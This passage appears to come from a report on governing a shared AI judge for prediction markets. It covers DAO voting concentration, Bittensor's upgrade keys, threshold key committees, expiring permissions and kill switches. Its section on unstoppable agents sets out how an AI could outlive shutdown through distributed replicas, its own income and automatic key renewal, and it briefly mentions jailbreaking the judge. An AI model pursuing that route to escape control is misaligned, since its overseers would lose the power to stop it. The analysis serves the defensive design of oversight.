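| Votes | The largest token holders and their delegates | Approve a harmful change or block a repair |

A cloud company can stop only the replicas it hosts, but a chip maker could revoke the certificates of every machine that uses its processors. Developers can't force anyone to approve an update, but if they are the only people who understand the software, voters can only accept their version or keep the old one.

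The smart contract that holds the approved-code list may itself have an administrator. If one person has a key that can replace the contract, that person can override a DAO's vote on the list.

The weights are the hardest part to remove from one company's control. FlashProve and Sable, the two largest proof systems, work with models that Meta and Alibaba trained. In March 2026, Covenant AI presented an alternative, a model with 72 billion weights. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants trained it, each with eight B200 GPUs, and that nobody needed permission to join. It compares the model's quality to that of models from 2023 or 2024. The 200 markets could use such a model to avoid depending on a large company, but they would probably get a worse judge.

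### How few delegates can decide a vote

Most DAOs let token holders delegate their votes to a representative. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied the 54 DAOs that met its criteria, out of all those listed on Tally, a website for DAO voting. Data on each delegate's voting power was available for 52 of them. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of all delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%.

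Madhwal and colleagues also counted how many delegates it takes to reach a quorum, the minimum number of votes for a decision to be valid. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could calculate this, the largest delegate could reach the quorum alone. Suppose a DAO has 10 million delegated votes and a quorum of 4 million. A delegate with 42% has 4.2 million votes and meets the quorum alone. The other delegates have 5.8 million and can still defeat a proposal that delegate supports, but only if enough of them vote. The researchers stress that their figures don't show that anyone has captured a DAO.

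Turnout therefore matters as much as the distribution of votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each cast more than 5% of a proposal's votes together control 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. Cryptocurrency exchanges also hold large amounts of voting tokens for their customers. The exchanges have never voted with these tokens, but technically they could.

Many studies instead use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person among many has everything. In *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), the Gini coefficient for voting power was above 0.94 in all five protocols studied and reached 0.99 in three. However, *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the coefficient measures inequality, not decentralisation. A system with a single voter has a Gini of 0, as does one with 9,000 equal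 voters. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises earlier studies for neglecting the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares, so it is 0.1 for ten equal holders (10 × 0.1²) and 1 for a single holder.

Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, identifies three voting mechanisms that add to the concentration of power: registering tokens before a vote, locking them up as stake, and delegation. DAOs introduced these to improve security or participation. Delegation carries an extra risk for a shared AI, because a delegate who owns few tokens may have little to lose if they take a bribe to approve a rigged model and the token's price collapses.

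Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of large token holders. A person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes instead of 10,000. But someone who puts one token in each of 10,000 accounts still gets 10,000 votes. The method therefore works only if the DAO can tell people apart, for example with an identity system like World's. Whoever controls that system then has some power over the vote.

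### Bittensor's stake and its three keys

Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, to provide AI services. In March 2026 it had 128 active subnets, which are separate markets for different tasks, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the AI work, and validators score it. The network combines the scores into a median weighted by stake, so validators with more than half of the stake can determine which answers count as good. If one validator with 60% of the stake gives an answer 2 points and all the others give it 9, the median is 2.

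Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets that were active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

These percentages make control look somewhat narrower than it was, because they include miners, who outnumber validators and don't need much stake to work. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Some subnets in the study also had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, which must include many that came and went, since only a few hundred can take part at once. With 10,000 wallets, the top 1% is 100 wallets. The HHI avoids this problem because tiny holders barely affect it. Its median for stake was 0.089, the same as if about 11 equal wallets held everything. That is still a small group, and one person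 can own several wallets.

Pay was also more closely related to stake than to quality. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.5 to 0.8, while the correlation between reward and the trust score that validators gave them was only 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, and they expected the upgrade to affect concentration.

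Control of the software is much more concentrated than stake. According to *Governance*, in Bittensor's own documentation, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades, and there is "no on-chain voting today". Any two of the three keys are enough, according to Bittensor's roadmap. Allen and colleagues, however, list Bittensor among the projects that use token-weighted voting. The two accounts are compatible only if "voting" means the stake-weighted scoring that distributes rewards, rather than a vote on upgrades.

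These keys became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant's accusation that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves denied being able to do this and said he had only sold tokens, as any holder could. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he didn't answer the claim that he effectively controlled the upgrade keys. TAO fell 15% after Covenant's announcement. Bittensor's documentation confirms that three keys, not the token holders, control upgrades, but it doesn't settle who was right about the payments.

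Bittensor plans to let a review panel cancel changes approved by the three key holders. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, only a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes, and the key holders would still have to approve each one. The panel would then review it, with up to 32 members drawn from subnet owners and large stakers. If all 32 seats were filled, 17 members would have to object within one to two days, or the change would take effect automatically. This would limit the key holders, but only weakly if the panel is slow to read an update. The system was not yet running in mid-2026. In April, the foundation also planned to spread the blockchain's own computers among several organisations within six months, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*.

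### Votes on how a model behaves

Bittensor's plan covers the network's software. Letting a community decide how an AI model should behave is more ambitious, and Allen and colleagues conclude that developers have explored this idea but not put it into practice. In one experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set. OpenAI funded similar experiments, which ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part and trouble combining views on divisive issues.

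The survey finds little reason for AI companies to give up control of their models. Blockchain projects have less control to give up, but even their votes have mostly covered technical settings. Modulus Labs and Giza, which work on proofs of AI computations, were exploring DAOs to govern their networks' parameters, not the models themselves.

Enforcing a vote is also difficult. A vote to move money can trigger the payment automatically, but a vote to train a model on certain data can't force anyone to do the training. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could lose a deposit if they fail to prove that they followed the vote, though proofs of training are far from ready for large models. A shared AI can already enforce a narrower vote on which finished model the 200 markets use, through a key service like dstack's.

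The voters would therefore do better to focus on testing. Most token holders can't tell how many layers a model needs, but they can agree that a new judge must reach a certain score on recently settled questions before it replaces the old one. They would still need experts to write the test, which would give those experts some of the power.

### How many key holders can expose or halt the model

Suppose that a key committee of n holders guards the shared AI's weights, and that any t of them can reconstruct the key. Then t holders can also collude to expose the model. The service stops when fewer than t holders are willing to help, so the number who can halt it by refusing is

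n − t + 1

With nine holders and a threshold of five, any five can expose the model and any five can halt it. If the threshold is raised to seven, exposing the model takes seven holders, but halting it takes only three. The numbers needed to expose and to halt the model always add up to one more than the number of holders, here 10, so making one attack harder makes the other easier.

The table assumes that each holder has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot to expose the model, and the same chance of refusing to help or being unavailable when the service needs the key:

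| Holders needed to run the model | Holders who can expose it | Holders who can halt it | Chance of exposure | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |

The holders' independence matters more than the exact threshold. If five of the nine holders work for the same company or live under the same government, one order could expose or halt the model. World sensibly chose a company and three universities in different countries, though all four depend on World for their role. Bittensor's two-of-three arrangement can survive the loss of one key, but all three keys belong to one foundation.

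Buterin saw a kill switch as a benefit of a singleton. A kill switch works well if a few key holders can stop the AI by refusing to decrypt, but this also lets them hold the service to ransom. A network can reduce this conflict by separating the power to pause from the power to decrypt. For example, any three of nine holders could make the markets' contracts reject new verdicts for 48 hours, while extending the pause would take five. Three bribed holders could then block verdicts for only two days, provided that the contract also stopped them from pausing repeatedly. Many DAOs already have something similar in their security councils, small groups with the power to overturn a vote.

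### Machines that already have the keys

Refusing to release keys stops only machines that still need them. A replica that already has its keys in memory can keep signing verdicts, and could sign a $50,000 payout even after the key holders vote unanimously to stop the model.

Permissions therefore have to expire. If each replica must renew its permission every 24 hours, a decision to stop the AI takes full effect within a day. A one-hour period would be safer against a rogue model, but any failure of the key service lasting more than an hour would stop the honest replicas too. The shorter period is better for a network where jailbreaks are expected but the key holders are reliable.

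The contracts that pay out should check the key's expiry date themselves, using the blockchain's time, because an operator might be able to tamper with a server's clock. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) includes such limits in its formal model of how AI agents use blockchains. In the model, whether an agent may make a transaction depends on the current state of the chain, so a rule can take account of a key's expiry date or how much the agent has already spent. With a limit of $500,000 a day, a compromised judge could settle ten of the 200 markets before the contracts rejected the next verdict.

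Expiry stops new signatures, but it can't take back secrets that a machine has already decrypted, including the weights. Once someone has copied the weights, they can run the model on any suitable computer, and no key committee can stop them. The markets can reject the copy's verdicts, but people can still use it to write scams or rehearse attacks on the official judge. With open weights, the switch only ends one service's authority to decide payouts, because anyone with a suitable computer can already run the model.

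Two of the singleton's goals conflict. Open weights let anyone recompute a verdict, but a switch that can stop every copy of the model requires weights that stay secret. For a market judge, the better choice is open weights and a switch on the payouts, since the main need is to protect the $10 million. Turning off payouts would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

### Agents that nobody can stop

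The argument for shared control is partly political. *decentralization*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Beadon on the blog Techdirt, discusses an August 2026 manifesto by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg objects to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". Masnick agrees with this objection but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust with delivering open AI. The 200 markets face a similar risk on a smaller scale. A company that runs their judge could raise its prices, favour certain traders or withdraw the service, and the markets could do little about it.

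If no company can stop a shared AI, it may be that nobody else can either. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. Anyone can open a cryptocurrency account and move money without registering, and payments are irreversible, so an AI agent could have its own funds without a bank that might freeze them.

A TEE can also remove the human owner, by having the program inside create the account's private key and never show it to anyone. In October 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and the TEE project Teleport tried this with an agent that had sole control of its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever hosted the machine could still stop the agent by unplugging it. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still treated which of these dangers are realistic, and how to limit them, as an open research problem.

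An agent would need copies on several hosts, an income to pay for them and a way to pass its keys to new machines to survive being unplugged. A well-built shared AI would have all three, because its replicas run in different places, the markets pay for its verdicts, and its key service gives keys to any machine with the right attestation. If the key service renews permissions automatically and nobody can change its contract, the AI keeps running as long as someone pays for its hosting.

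The danger then depends largely on whether renewal requires a human decision. Automatic renewal avoids the risk that human key holders will take bribes or give in to threats. But if someone finds a text that makes the judge answer "Yes" every time, an automatic service will keep signing false verdicts until the money is gone. Giving a few people the power to pause the service temporarily seems worth the risk of abuse, but a power to replace the model overnight does not, because whoever controls it can also choose who wins.

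Applications can also switch judges, since each market's contract can name a backup to use if the shared one fails. If every market switches, the shared judge can still run, but it has no influence over the $10 million.

### When every market stops at once

Stopping a shared AI can hurt the people who rely on it, even when it is the right decision. Suppose that any service has a 1% chance of being down on settlement day. If each of the 200 markets runs its own model and the failures are independent, two markets will be stuck on average. If they share one model, the average is the same, but all 200 are stuck on one day in a hundred. On that day $10 million is frozen, and the traders' losses come all at once. A supplier whose payment contract uses the same judge wouldn't get paid either.

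Allen and colleagues compare this to finance, where regulators and banks try to prevent one failure from spreading. They think the problem could be worse with AI agents, which seem less naturally diverse than people, and they suggest designing systems to be diverse. For the 200 markets, that would mean a backup judge with a different model, different software and preferably different key holders, since a second replica of the same model would fail for the same reason as the first.

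Human arbitrators are the last resort if the shared AI stops, but they may not be able to keep up. At UMA's usual rate, about three of the 200 markets would be disputed. Without the AI, all 200 would need a human decision, about 67 times the normal workload. The markets could hold the money until the arbitrators worked through the queue, starting with the contracts where delay does the most harm.

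Cancelling the bets and returning everyone's money, though simpler, would give losing traders a reason to cause the halt. A trader about to lose $40,000 could pay three key holders $10,000 each to refuse their help, get the $40,000 back, and end up $10,000 better off than if the bet had been settled.
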